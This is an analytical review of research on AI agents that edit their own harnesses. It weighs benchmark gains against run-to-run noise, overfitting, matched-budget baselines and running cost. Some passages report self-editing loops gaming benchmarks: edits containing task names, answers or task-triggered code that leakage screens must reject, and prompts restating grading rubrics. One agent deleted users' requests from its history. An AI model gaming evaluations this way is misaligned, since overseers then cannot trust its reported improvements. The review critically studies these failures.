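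The paper's repeated measurements suggest less noise. In two other experiments on all 89 tasks, the unedited harness scored 59.4% and 56.9% with GPT-5.4 mini, and 75.3% and 75.9% with GPT-5.4. Noise of that size, scaled to 34 tasks, would lower the detectable gain to about 5 points. Both estimates leave out the variation between runs of AHE, which would raise them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a gain of 10 points or more, but little evidence for or against a gain of 3 points.

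Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting, but their results do not support this. In a matched-budget experiment where they evolved and tested harnesses on the same tasks, average pass@1 rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. That left a gain of only about two points to lose on unseen tasks, and the test on those tasks could not have distinguished a two-point gain from none. A simpler explanation is that AHE did little for these agents on any Terminal-Bench task. Choosing the final version with 10 validation tasks, each worth ten points, may not have helped either.

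Their other explanations are more convincing. The agents already scored well on Terminal-Bench, and a command line with a short prompt may be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve at all.

### Small test sets and larger ones

Many tests on unseen tasks are even smaller. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 100 cases, with 81 used for improvement and 19 for testing. Scores rose by 11.1 points on the first group and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the second. The paper treats the match as unlikely to be a coincidence, but with the same 26% rate of changed results, an unedited agent would gain at least two cases about one time in four. The paper is more cautious about its other test sets, which have four to eight cases each.

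*DarwinX* (2026) follows a sound procedure. Its developers evolved the agent on 94 tasks and used 41 others only after freezing the harness. With Claude Opus 4.8, the evolved agent solved 28 of those 41 tasks (68.3%), while Claude Code, a coding agent built by engineers, solved 27 (65.9%).

Larger test sets are possible. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolved a harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and kept the other 450 for testing. If the noise per task is the same, the smallest gain that 450 tasks can detect is less than a third of the smallest gain that 34 tasks can detect.

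Testing on several benchmarks helps too. *Raven* (2026) describes HarnessBank, a method that chooses harnesses by their scores on training tasks, and tests the chosen harnesses on other tasks from seven benchmarks. With Qwen3.6-27B, the evolved harness did better on all seven. If the edits made no difference, it would do better on all seven less than one time in a hundred.

The best evidence of this kind comes from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. Its loop drew tasks from five benchmarks at once and never ran the test tasks during evolution. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the test tasks rose by 4.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.6) and GLM-5.3's by 5.26 (1.4 to 9.1). Three complete runs with GPT-5.6 Sol finished within 0.8 points of one another.

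Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the score rose from 66.7% to an average of 84.7%. AHE had achieved no gain on that benchmark. Much of this contrast is probably explained by the starting harness, which had 49 lines and did not limit the length of a command's output or how long a command could run.

Weaker models did not benefit in the same way. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain of 1.9 points could be due to chance, but GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of 9.2 points was too large for that. Luna had added a function that deleted old messages, including users' requests, when the history grew long. The agent then kept searching for the information it had lost. Luna treated these searches as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The loop had no validation step that could have rejected these edits.

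### Moving to a different benchmark

The harness from GPT-5.6 Sol's first run also raised the average score on five benchmarks that were not used to evolve it. The gain was 12.5 points, more than on the original five. Nearly all of it came from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a large collection of documents. The starting harness crashed on 65 of those tasks because the search results were too long for the model. The evolved harness shortened the results and answered 57 of the 65 correctly, which raised the score from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The edits fixed a basic defect and helped on tasks where it had caused failures.

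In *RRSI* (September 2026), Xia, Han and colleagues try to make such transfer more common. The name stands for regularised recursive self-improvement. In machine learning, regularisation means restricting a model so that it does not fit its training data too closely. RRSI lets the proposer change any part of the harness but places five main restrictions on how the loop may use its scores.

The first is a shrinking edit budget. In round t of T, a candidate may combine at most

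b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

separate edits, converted to a whole number. In the coding experiment the budget falls from four edits to one over 20 rounds. Early candidates can combine changes that need each other, and later ones change a single thing, so the loop can tell which edit moved the score.

RRSI next screens each candidate for leakage before any evaluation. A model acting as critic reads the candidate's diff and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use a similar filter, which also rejects code that runs only when words from particular tasks appear. It is unclear how much RRSI's screen contributes. In the coding run, it rejected only one of 38 candidates outright, and only because the proposer had mislabelled the component it was changing.

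The third restriction is a noise floor. A candidate's score must satisfy

Ŝ(candidate) ≥ S* − δ,

where S* is the best score so far and δ is the spread between repeated evaluations of the unedited harness. This stops the agent from getting steadily worse through many small losses. On Terminal-Bench, δ was 3 successes out of 178 attempts, or 1.7 points. That seems low, since a 26% rate of changed results would give a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

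A cost condition applies to candidates whose gain exceeds δ. If ΔS is the gain and ΔC the relative increase in tokens, the rule requires

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS.

In the coding experiment, this allows a 10% increase in tokens plus 25% for each additional success, so a candidate with seven more successes may use up to 185% more. A candidate whose gain is within the noise gets no credit for it there, so it has to save tokens or introduce a kind of component that no accepted edit has used before.

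The last restriction is pruning. If no edit to a component has produced a measured gain in the last four or five rounds, the proposer is instructed to remove what earlier edits added to that component.

Two candidates from the first coding round each included advice on long-running jobs and a reminder for the agent to check its work before finishing. One gained 3.9 points and became the new incumbent. The other gained 1.7 points, within the noise, while using 26% more tokens, and the loop discarded it.

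### RRSI against four other methods

In the main comparison, each method started from the same harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, and evolved it on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The researchers then tested the evolved harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. JobBench and APEX-Agents grade against written criteria, and GDPval compares the agent's work with a human expert's. Besides Meta-Harness and AHE, the competing methods were TTHE, which is designed to edit a harness while it is in use, and HarnessX, which builds harnesses from standard parts.

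| Harness | Harvey LAB, evolve set | Harvey LAB, unseen tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Average of the three new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 36.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 39.7 |
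| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 40.7 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 43.6 |

All five methods gained about two points on the unseen Harvey LAB tasks, but those gains did not predict how they did on the three new benchmarks. TTHE scored below the starting harness on all three, AHE on two and HarnessX on one. With only the unseen tasks from the same benchmark, the five methods would have looked about equally good.

The contents of the final harnesses suggest why. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that restated how Harvey LAB awards marks. TTHE added about 8,500 words, including a long passage that applies only to documents with tracked changes. Neither addition named a task, so a simple search for copied answers would have found nothing. RRSI kept four edits out of the 32 candidates it evaluated. These edits make the agent reread the file it has written and look for gaps, such as a figure from the source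 documents that is missing from the result.

### Which of RRSI's gains exceed the noise?

Xia and colleagues tested their own method and ran the rival methods themselves, so the comparison deserves more scrutiny than an independent one would. They provide much of what a reader needs to check it, including a 95% confidence interval, based on resampling the tasks, for each gain over the starting harness. They also repeated every RRSI search from the beginning.

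The gains of 4.7, 3.5 and 3.7 points on the three new office benchmarks look solid, since none of their intervals includes zero. Combining the intervals gives an average gain of 3.9 points, plus or minus about 1.5. The second search ended with an average score of 43.7%, almost the same as the first. With the same margin of error, Meta-Harness's gain of 0.9 points and AHE's loss of 0.5 are indistinguishable from no change, while TTHE's loss of 1.7 is just large enough to suggest real harm.

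RRSI's three-point lead over Meta-Harness is less certain because the paper gives only one result for each rival. Zeng and colleagues found that separate runs of Meta-Harness could produce very different agents, at least with a small model on OfficeQA.

After evolution on Terminal-Bench, the agent gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in the first search and 1.4 in the second. Both gains are measured against the same baseline score of 82.0%, so if that score was low by chance, both are too large. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs of an unchanged agent on this benchmark. Unless the scores are averages over several attempts, a gain this small could be noise, although the reported interval of 1.1 to 4.0 excludes zero.

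Language models graded all three new office benchmarks, so an agent that had learned to get high scores from such graders would also do better on them. The engineering experiment avoids this problem because simulators grade its test tasks, Frontier-Eng. A harness evolved on a different set of design tasks scored 22.0% on Frontier-Eng, against 17.7% for the starting harness. The second search also gave 22.0%. The interval for the gain is wide, from 1.1 to 12.1 points, and the gain amounts to roughly two more top marks over 47 tasks.

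It is harder to say which restrictions matter. Without any of them, the same loop scored 92.8% on the evolve set and 40.3% on the new benchmarks, so together they lowered the evolve-set score by 2.3 points and raised the new-benchmark score by 3.3. Removing only the limits on proposals gave 41.9% on the new benchmarks, and removing only the limits on acceptance gave 41.0%. Every removal lowered the score on the new benchmarks, but each difference is small for a single run, and no experiment removes one restriction at a time.

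RRSI's agent also used 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting agent, so some of its gain may come from extra computation. Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, because the unrestricted loop's agent used even more tokens and transferred worse.

### Moving to a different model

Xia and colleagues also took a coding harness that had evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash and ran it with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 11.2% to 14.6%. The gain is three tasks out of 89, and the same 89 tasks had guided the search, so the result is weak evidence that the improvement carries over to new models or new tasks.

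The edits in Self-Harness give some idea of what might carry over to other models. On AppWorld, all three models got a rule about reading complete lists of records. The rule addresses a feature of the applications, so it would probably help a fourth model. The edits differed more on Terminal-Bench. MiniMax M2.5 needed a reminder to create its output file early, while GLM-5 needed one to make its changes to system settings persist between commands. A model that already does these things would gain little from either reminder.

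## Would the same computation help as much without self-editing?

An improvement loop runs an agent on the same tasks repeatedly, which raises the chance of at least one success even if the agent doesn't change. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once.

Claude Opus 4.6 solves about 70% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks on a single attempt and about 85% within five attempts. The second figure would be 99.8% if attempts were independent and every task had the same 70% chance of success, but some tasks fail nearly every time. The gain of roughly 15 points from extra attempts is larger than the median gain of 9.3 points that Zeng and colleagues found in published work on self-editing. To separate the effects of self-editing and extra computation, researchers need a matched-budget baseline,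 which gets the same feedback and computation but cannot edit the agent.

### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared four ways to use five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. All four started from a harness that gave the model only a command line.

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement revises the same solution from one attempt to the next.
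- Harness evolution edits a single harness that all the tasks share.
- Per-task harness adaptation, which the paper calls "harness scaling", gives each task its own harness and edits it between attempts at that task.

In one experiment, the only feedback was the model's own judgment of its work. In the other, the methods could also use the benchmark's unit tests. The table gives percentages. The first column is the average for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the other two columns are for Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

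| Method | No tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 69.9 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 83.1 | 90.4 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 73.0 | 83.2 |
| Per-task harness adaptation | 71.8 | 83.1 | 89.9 |

Without tests, harness evolution ended slightly below the unedited harness, while parallel sampling gained four points. If 26% of tasks change result between runs, as in the robot example, the difference between two methods in the first column has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The five-point gap between parallel sampling and harness evolution is therefore probably real, but the half-point gap between parallel sampling and per-task adaptation is too small to distinguish from run-to-run noise.

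When tests are available, parallel sampling has the same pass@1 and pass@5 because the tests identify a successful attempt whenever there is one. A user without hidden tests cannot select attempts this way. Harness evolution's 73.0% measures single attempts, so parallel sampling's 12-point lead mostly reflects this perfect selection. Pass@5 is a fairer comparison, and by that measure harness evolution still solved no more tasks than five attempts with the original harness.

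Per-task adaptation did about as well as sequential refinement. This may be because many of the edits recorded facts about one task, such as which version of a program to install or which commands had wasted time. An agent revising its own solution can use the same information without storing it in a harness. The results were similar when the budget was doubled to ten attempts. With tests, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a pass@1 of 90.5% with per-task adaptation, 89.6% with sequential refinement and 88.7% with parallel sampling, compared with 73.6% with harness evolution.

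Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not count the computation used to write the edits in the budget, which slightly favours self-editing. The omitted amount is probably small, since *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that evaluating harnesses takes considerably more computation than generating the changes.

### An edit is paid for once

A defender of self-editing could say that this comparison ignores the main advantage of an edit. Once a better harness is found, each future task needs only one attempt instead of the five that parallel sampling uses.

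The point at which an edit becomes cheaper is easy to calculate. Let F be the cost of the search, a the cost of one attempt with the unedited agent, b the cost of one attempt with the edited agent, and k the number of attempts that sampling uses. After n further tasks, the edited agent has cost F + nb and sampling has cost nka. The edit breaks even at

n = F/(ka − b).

Five rounds on 89 tasks use 445 attempts. If an attempt takes the same computation before and after the edits, the edited agent saves four attempts on each new task. It therefore makes up for the 445 attempts after about 111 new tasks, which is very few for an agent in daily use.

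But the calculation assumes that one attempt with the edited agent is as good as five with the unedited agent. That was not true on Terminal-Bench, and the same method produced no average gain on the unseen tasks described in the previous section. The defence works only for edits that help on new tasks, which has to be shown separately.

### What repeated attempts cannot replace

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a harness gain remains when the unedited agent gets many more attempts. They used Meta-Harness to improve several agents, then compared each with its original version at up to 64 or 128 attempts per task.

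On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points, but the lead was three points with 64 attempts per task. With 64 attempts, the original agent solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once, and the new one solved 49 of those and seven others. Most of the pass@1 gain therefore came from solving the same tasks more often. That is still valuable to a user who sees one answer and cannot check it, because 64 attempts are useful only if there is a way to recognise the correct one.

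For some questions, more attempts with the original harness would not have helped. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and missed the necessary article in all 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Such cases were uncommon among the hard HotpotQA questions, where coverage at 128 attempts rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%. On hard AppWorld tasks it rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, or four to six more tasks out of 63.

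Two other studies found that self-editing beat repeated attempts. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a search over teams of agents solved 42.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29 million tokens. Ten attempts by an ordinary agent, with a model choosing among them, solved 37.8% and used 40 million tokens.

The other result is much larger. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let an agent edit its harness while it answered 50 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. The agent scored 50.0%, compared with 12.0% for one attempt by the unedited agent and 16.0% for ten attempts followed by a vote. Self-editing and voting each ran a harness ten times per question, but this count left out the computation used to write and judge edits, and any difference in how many tokens the harnesses used.

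The choice of questions also put voting at a disadvantage. Nie and colleagues selected the 50 from questions that the unedited agent had repeatedly missed, and a vote among answers that are usually wrong will usually be wrong too. But the edits did contain something useful. When GPT-5.5 ran the finished harnesses on the same questions without further editing, its score rose from 36.0% to 68.0%. Among other things, the edits made the agent look up how the database stored a value before filtering on it, and more votes would not provide that information. The finished harnesses may also have made more model calls per question, which could account for some of the gain.

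### Long games

Because the models already did well on Terminal-Bench, Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tried two sets of games that were harder and less familiar.

ARC-AGI-3 contains visual puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. A level's score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human:

score = min(1.15, (human actions/agent actions)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the full score. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game, and the comparison used its best score over the whole run.

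The starting point was VISTA, a harness for visual games, with its note-taking functions switched off. One version of the self-editing agent could keep notes, and another could also write its own tools, skills and hooks (rules that run automatically when a given event occurs).

| Model | No editing | Notes only | Whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

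With Claude Opus 4.8, editing the whole harness raised the score on 19 of the 25 games and lowered it on four, a result that would very rarely happen by chance. The average number of levels completed per game rose from 4.5 to 6.2 for Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra, out of an average of 7.3. Some of the improvement was in efficiency. For Terra, adding tools to notes raised the score by 12 points but the average number of levels completed by only 0.2.

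In the game tr87, players have to match symbols that may be rotated or reflected. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, wrote long lists of failed combinations and was still on the second level after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that read the symbols from the pixels and compared them in every orientation. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

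These games suit self-editing well. The agents had plenty of room to improve. The rules were unfamiliar, so the model could not rely on what it had learned in training, and it learned something new about how the game worked from each action. The agents could also keep using a tool once they had written it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times in total, or about 12 times each.

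Those 132 tool runs also weaken the comparison, because the experiment matched the number of game actions but not the amount of computation. An agent could search through thousands of moves in its own code without using up its action budget, and the fixed agent had no functions for saving such tools. Every agent also started afresh on each game, so there is no evidence that a harness developed on one game would help on the next. With a stronger model there may be nothing left to gain, since VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0 and notes alone.

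EdgeBench gives a fairer comparison. In five of its tasks, the agent writes a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park. Both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the harness. The researchers began with Claude Code and Codex, which engineers had already developed extensively.

With self-editing, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, over two runs of each method. Self-editing scored higher in seven of the ten pairings of model and game. Again, each score was the best reached at any time, which favours a method whose results vary more. The advantage also took time to appear. After two hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.8 with self-editing and 41.0 without it.

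### The same agent with editing switched off

A simpler control is to run the same agent twice, once with the ability to edit itself and once without. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exo* with an agent that edits its harness during ordinary work. A protected layer keeps the agent's history and checks that each new version of its code builds before switching to it, but does not test whether the edit helps. The agent can see the cost of its past model calls and decides for itself what to change.

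Both agents had the same starting tools and memory, and received the same feedback on a series of learning tasks. On AppWorld, they learned from 50 tasks and then attempted 100 variants without feedback. Over three runs, both passed 96.9% of the variants, but the self-editing agent cost 61% less per task ($0.141, compared with $0.359 for the other agent). On SREGym, where agents diagnose faults in running services, the self-editing agent cost 35% less on 20 new incidents, and its median diagnosis took 53 seconds instead of 81. Krentsel and colleagues describe the agents' correctness on SREGym as comparable, though 20 incidents may be too few to reveal a modest loss.

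Self-editing saved money on AppWorld even with the cost of learning included. Over all 150 tasks, the total cost was $57.36 without self-editing and $32.70 with it. Subtracting the cost of the later tasks leaves about $21.50 for the learning period without self-editing and $18.60 with it, so the edits had already saved more than they cost by the end of that period. In one run, the self-editing agent became cheaper overall at the ninth task.

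The agent wrote a tool that fetched the documentation for several applications at once, which helped reduce the number of model calls by 27%. It also moved a changing task list out of its standing instructions. More of each request then matched earlier requests, so the model provider could reuse stored results at a lower price. The share of input billed at that price rose from 57.5% to 86.1%. Based on the total bill and the number of calls, each call cost about 46% less, so a good part of the saving depends on how providers charge for repeated text.

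The two agents differed at the start only in whether they could edit themselves, so this is good evidence that self-editing saved money. It doesn't show that self-editing helped the agent solve more tasks. A pass rate of 96.9% on AppWorld left almost no room for improvement, and the later tasks were variants of scenarios the agent had already practised.

The savings also require tasks that repeat and a model that can take advantage of the repetition. In the online game RuneScape, Exo cost $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi, another coding agent. Each quest needs different steps, so the tools Exo wrote for one were of little use in others. On AppWorld with the weaker GPT-5 mini, the agent did not reuse its new tools on later tasks, and costs hardly changed.

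### Gains that cost more to run

An edit can also raise the score while making every attempt use more computation. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced 16 edited agents by running four improvement methods on two harnesses and two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking (a set of customer-service tasks). All the agents used GPT-5.4 and attempted every task eight times.

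The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16, and for eight of those 11 the cost per attempt rose too. The three exceptions all came from MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench. MiniSWE is a small harness whose source code the agent could edit. With AHE, for example, MiniSWE's success rate rose from 65.9% to 70.2% while the cost per attempt fell from $0.774 to $0.639.

Even that saving, $0.135 per attempt, would take about 6,300 attempts to cover the $853 cost of the search. The comparison with repeated sampling is much more favourable to self-editing. On τ³-Banking, four attempts by the AHE agent solved 56.7% of tasks at least once for $3.56 per task, whereas eight attempts by the unedited agent solved 54.6% for $6.23. The $1,235 search would pay for itself after about 460 tasks if the successful attempts could be identified and the benefit were the same on new tasks. The search had used feedback from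 about half of these tasks, so the benefit on new ones could well be smaller.

The earlier *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared the cost per correct answer of automatically designed agents with that of agents designed by people, counting the fixed cost of automatic design as well as the cost of running the agent. Automatic design paid off after about 15,000 questions on two of the four question-answering benchmarks and never paid off on the other two.

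Cost per correct answer can be too strict a test because it ignores how much an answer is worth. AHE's edits to the Codex harness raised the Terminal-Bench success rate by about two points and the cost of each attempt by $0.084, so each additional solved task cost about $4. That is cheap if the task would have taken an engineer an hour. Reports of a gain should include the cost as well as the score, so that readers can judge whether the gain is worth the money for their own use.

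A single price for a harness may not be enough, since its cost also depends on the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. The differences came from the fixed text sent with every step, how much history the harness kept and how many steps the model took. A harness that sends little text per step can still be expensive if the model needs more steps.

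Self-editing loops can select edits partly by running cost. Xia and colleagues, for example, limit the extra tokens an edit may use. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, AGE, accepts a candidate with an unchanged score only if it is cheaper to run. Its agents gained 3.5 to 7.9 points, and three of the four cost less to run than the originals. However, AGE's design drew on experiments that had already used the test tasks from both benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on other tasks.

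Each of the 16 edited agents solved some tasks that its original version had never solved in eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some tasks that the original version had solved. One gained 13 tasks and lost 10 while its average success rate rose by 5.2 points. Wang, Wang and colleagues see the losses as a hidden downside of evolution, but chance alone would produce some of them. A task with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. An unchanged agent tested twice would therefore appear to lose such a task about a quarter of the time and to gain it equally often. Without a second set of eight attempts by the original agents, nobody can tell how many of the losses the edits caused.

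The gains carried over unevenly. The average success rate on the test tasks rose for 10 of the 16 agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues also ran the banking agents on τ²-bench, a related set of customer-service tasks, and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE. The mean change in success rate was +0.3 points on τ²-bench and −0.5 on DeepSWE. All four edited versions of MiniSWE improved on τ²-bench, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, and all four got worse on DeepSWE, by 0.2 to 2.3 points.

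On DeepSWE, seven of the eight agents nevertheless solved more tasks at least once in eight attempts. For the Codex agent edited by AHE, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the average success rate stayed at 45%. That could be a real improvement for a user who can check several attempts, but the edits didn't help a user who runs the agent only once.

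## Do gains build on one another over repeated rounds?

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's score on unseen bugs rises from 40% to 60% over ten rounds of editing. People could draw three conclusions from this, and each needs its own evidence.

- The agent is better at its tasks. A higher score on held-out tasks is enough to support this.
- The agent keeps improving when the loop runs again. This takes a further round that raises the score without undoing earlier gains.
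- The agent has become better at producing improvements. This takes a comparison of improvers rather than of agents.

An improver is everything that turns failed runs into an edit, including the proposer's instructions, tools and memory. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a process can keep producing better agents even if its update strategy stays fixed. The gains over the ten rounds may simply have come from working through a list of easy repairs.

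### Freezing the improver

Comparing the gains from successive rounds doesn't show whether the improver got better. The first rounds fix the easiest failures, so a good improver in round ten may gain less than a poor one did in round one.

A fairer test takes the improver from an early round and the improver from a late round, freezes both, and gives them the same new starting agent and the same budget. Let G(I, A, B) be the average gain on unseen tasks when improver I edits agent A with budget B. The improver has become better, at least for agents like A, if

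G(I_late, A, B) > G(I_early, A, B).

The starting agent should be new because the late improver may have retained specific repairs to the old one. Each improver also has to run several times because results vary between runs.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "positive recursive gain" by comparing a system with a predecessor that helped make it. The system shows this gain if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources.

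*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two controls that help explain why one improver outperforms another. A fixed-improver control keeps the original improver while the rest of the system changes. A frozen-knowledge control keeps the new improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs. If the new improver loses its lead without that knowledge, the lead came from the knowledge rather than from a better procedure.

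Most self-editing systems cannot show that the improver itself gets better because, as Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the improver is almost always a fixed program. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) states that the model that repeatedly revises its package of skills for embodied agents keeps the same weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine included a control with a fixed improver, which finished 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench, but each version's result came from a single run.

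### A second round on new tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether an agent that had already been optimised once could benefit from a second round. They used 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a starting agent built on GPT-5.5. In phase one, each optimisation method had 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 of the tasks, and the researchers then tested each resulting agent on all 22. In phase two, each method had another 200 runs to improve its own phase-one agent, this time using all 22 tasks.

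Three researchers at the company RELAI compared its product, RELAI-VCL, with GEPA and Meta-Harness. GEPA edited only the prompt and Meta-Harness edited the harness code, while RELAI-VCL could edit both, as well as tools, memory and skills. RELAI-VCL also rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

Each agent attempted every task twice. The table gives the pass rates, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

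| Agent | 12 tasks, after phase one | All 22 tasks, after phase one | All 22 tasks, after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 56.8% (25 of 44) | 56.8% (25 of 44) |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17) | 54.5% (24) | 72.7% (32) |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% (16) | 68.2% (30) | 59.1% (26) |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19) | 72.7% (32) | 77.3% (34) |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that gains compounded only with RELAI-VCL, but its second round added two successes in 44 attempts. If 26% of attempts change result when an unchanged agent runs again, as in the earlier robot example, the difference between two tests has a standard deviation of 3.4 successes, so chance could explain the second-round gain. RELAI-VCL's total gain of nine successes over the unedited agent is more convincing, although the loop had used all 22 tasks by then.

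After phase one, GEPA's agent fell below the unedited agent by a single attempt. Its prompt is better evidence of overfitting. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after phase one and 195 after phase two, and the added lines were named lessons for individual tasks. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the results on the ten new tasks alone. The unedited agent succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, GEPA's agent in 7, RELAI-VCL's in 13 and Meta-Harness's in 14. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished, and its agent transferred at least as well as RELAI-VCL's.

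The study also lacks a control that would show whether phase two built on phase one. GEPA reached 72.7% after both phases, but it might have done as well by starting from the unedited agent with all 22 tasks and one budget of 200 runs, in which case phase one would have contributed nothing. The comparison doesn't establish that RELAI-VCL did better because it rejects regressions, since it could also edit more parts of the harness than the other methods could. Running it without the rule against regressions would separate the two explanations.

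### Early gains and harmful edits

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed longer runs in *Evo-Bench*. Nine models each edited a harness for the same task-solving model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for up to 20 rounds or 48 hours, and could test their edits on 160 validation tasks. The researchers then scored each final harness on 448 other tasks that involved web research, office work or general agent work. The harness that the nine models used to make their edits never changed, so Evo-Bench measures how well a model improves another agent, not whether it gets better at making improvements.

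The table gives scores on the unseen tasks for four of the nine models. The last row combines harnesses that engineers built for each kind of work.

| Who wrote the harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
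| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The overall score is an average over five benchmarks, and the two that test search account for 13.1 of the 16.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained. The starting harness had only a command line and a way to submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages, and a loop can gain from adding such missing tools only once.

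The choice of tasks probably makes the gains look larger than they would on ordinary benchmarks. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, based on 12 harnesses from earlier runs. Three of the four models in those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, took the top three places on the final benchmark. The selection may have favoured the kinds of edits these models tend to write.

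Huang and colleagues report that models often found good harnesses early and then made them worse. They infer this from the best validation score so far, averaged over all rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 led on that measure with 51.4, but its final harness scored 45.8 on unseen tasks, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is weak evidence that later edits did harm, because a best-so-far score cannot fall, tends to include lucky results, and comes from different tasks than the final score. Scoring the harness from every round on the unseen tasks would test the claim directly.

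The harm was clearer when Qwen3.7-Max edited a harness for GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The search score rose from 18.0 to 38.3, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. The overall score still rose by 4.7 points, so the edits could have passed an acceptance rule based only on the average. The loss on general tasks is far too large to be due to chance on 64 tasks, though it could have come from any round.

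However, when Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 time budgets of 24, 36 and 48 hours, both models' final scores rose with each increase. They ran every experiment in the study only once, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

A harness can also become harder to use as it grows. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) added tools, skills or specialist agents in stages and retested agents on tasks from earlier stages. Performance fell by 12.1% as the number of tools grew, by 13.8% with skills and by 46.4% with specialist agents, even though everything the earlier tasks required was still available. The researchers supplied these additions, but an agent that writes itself a new tool every round could run into the same problem.

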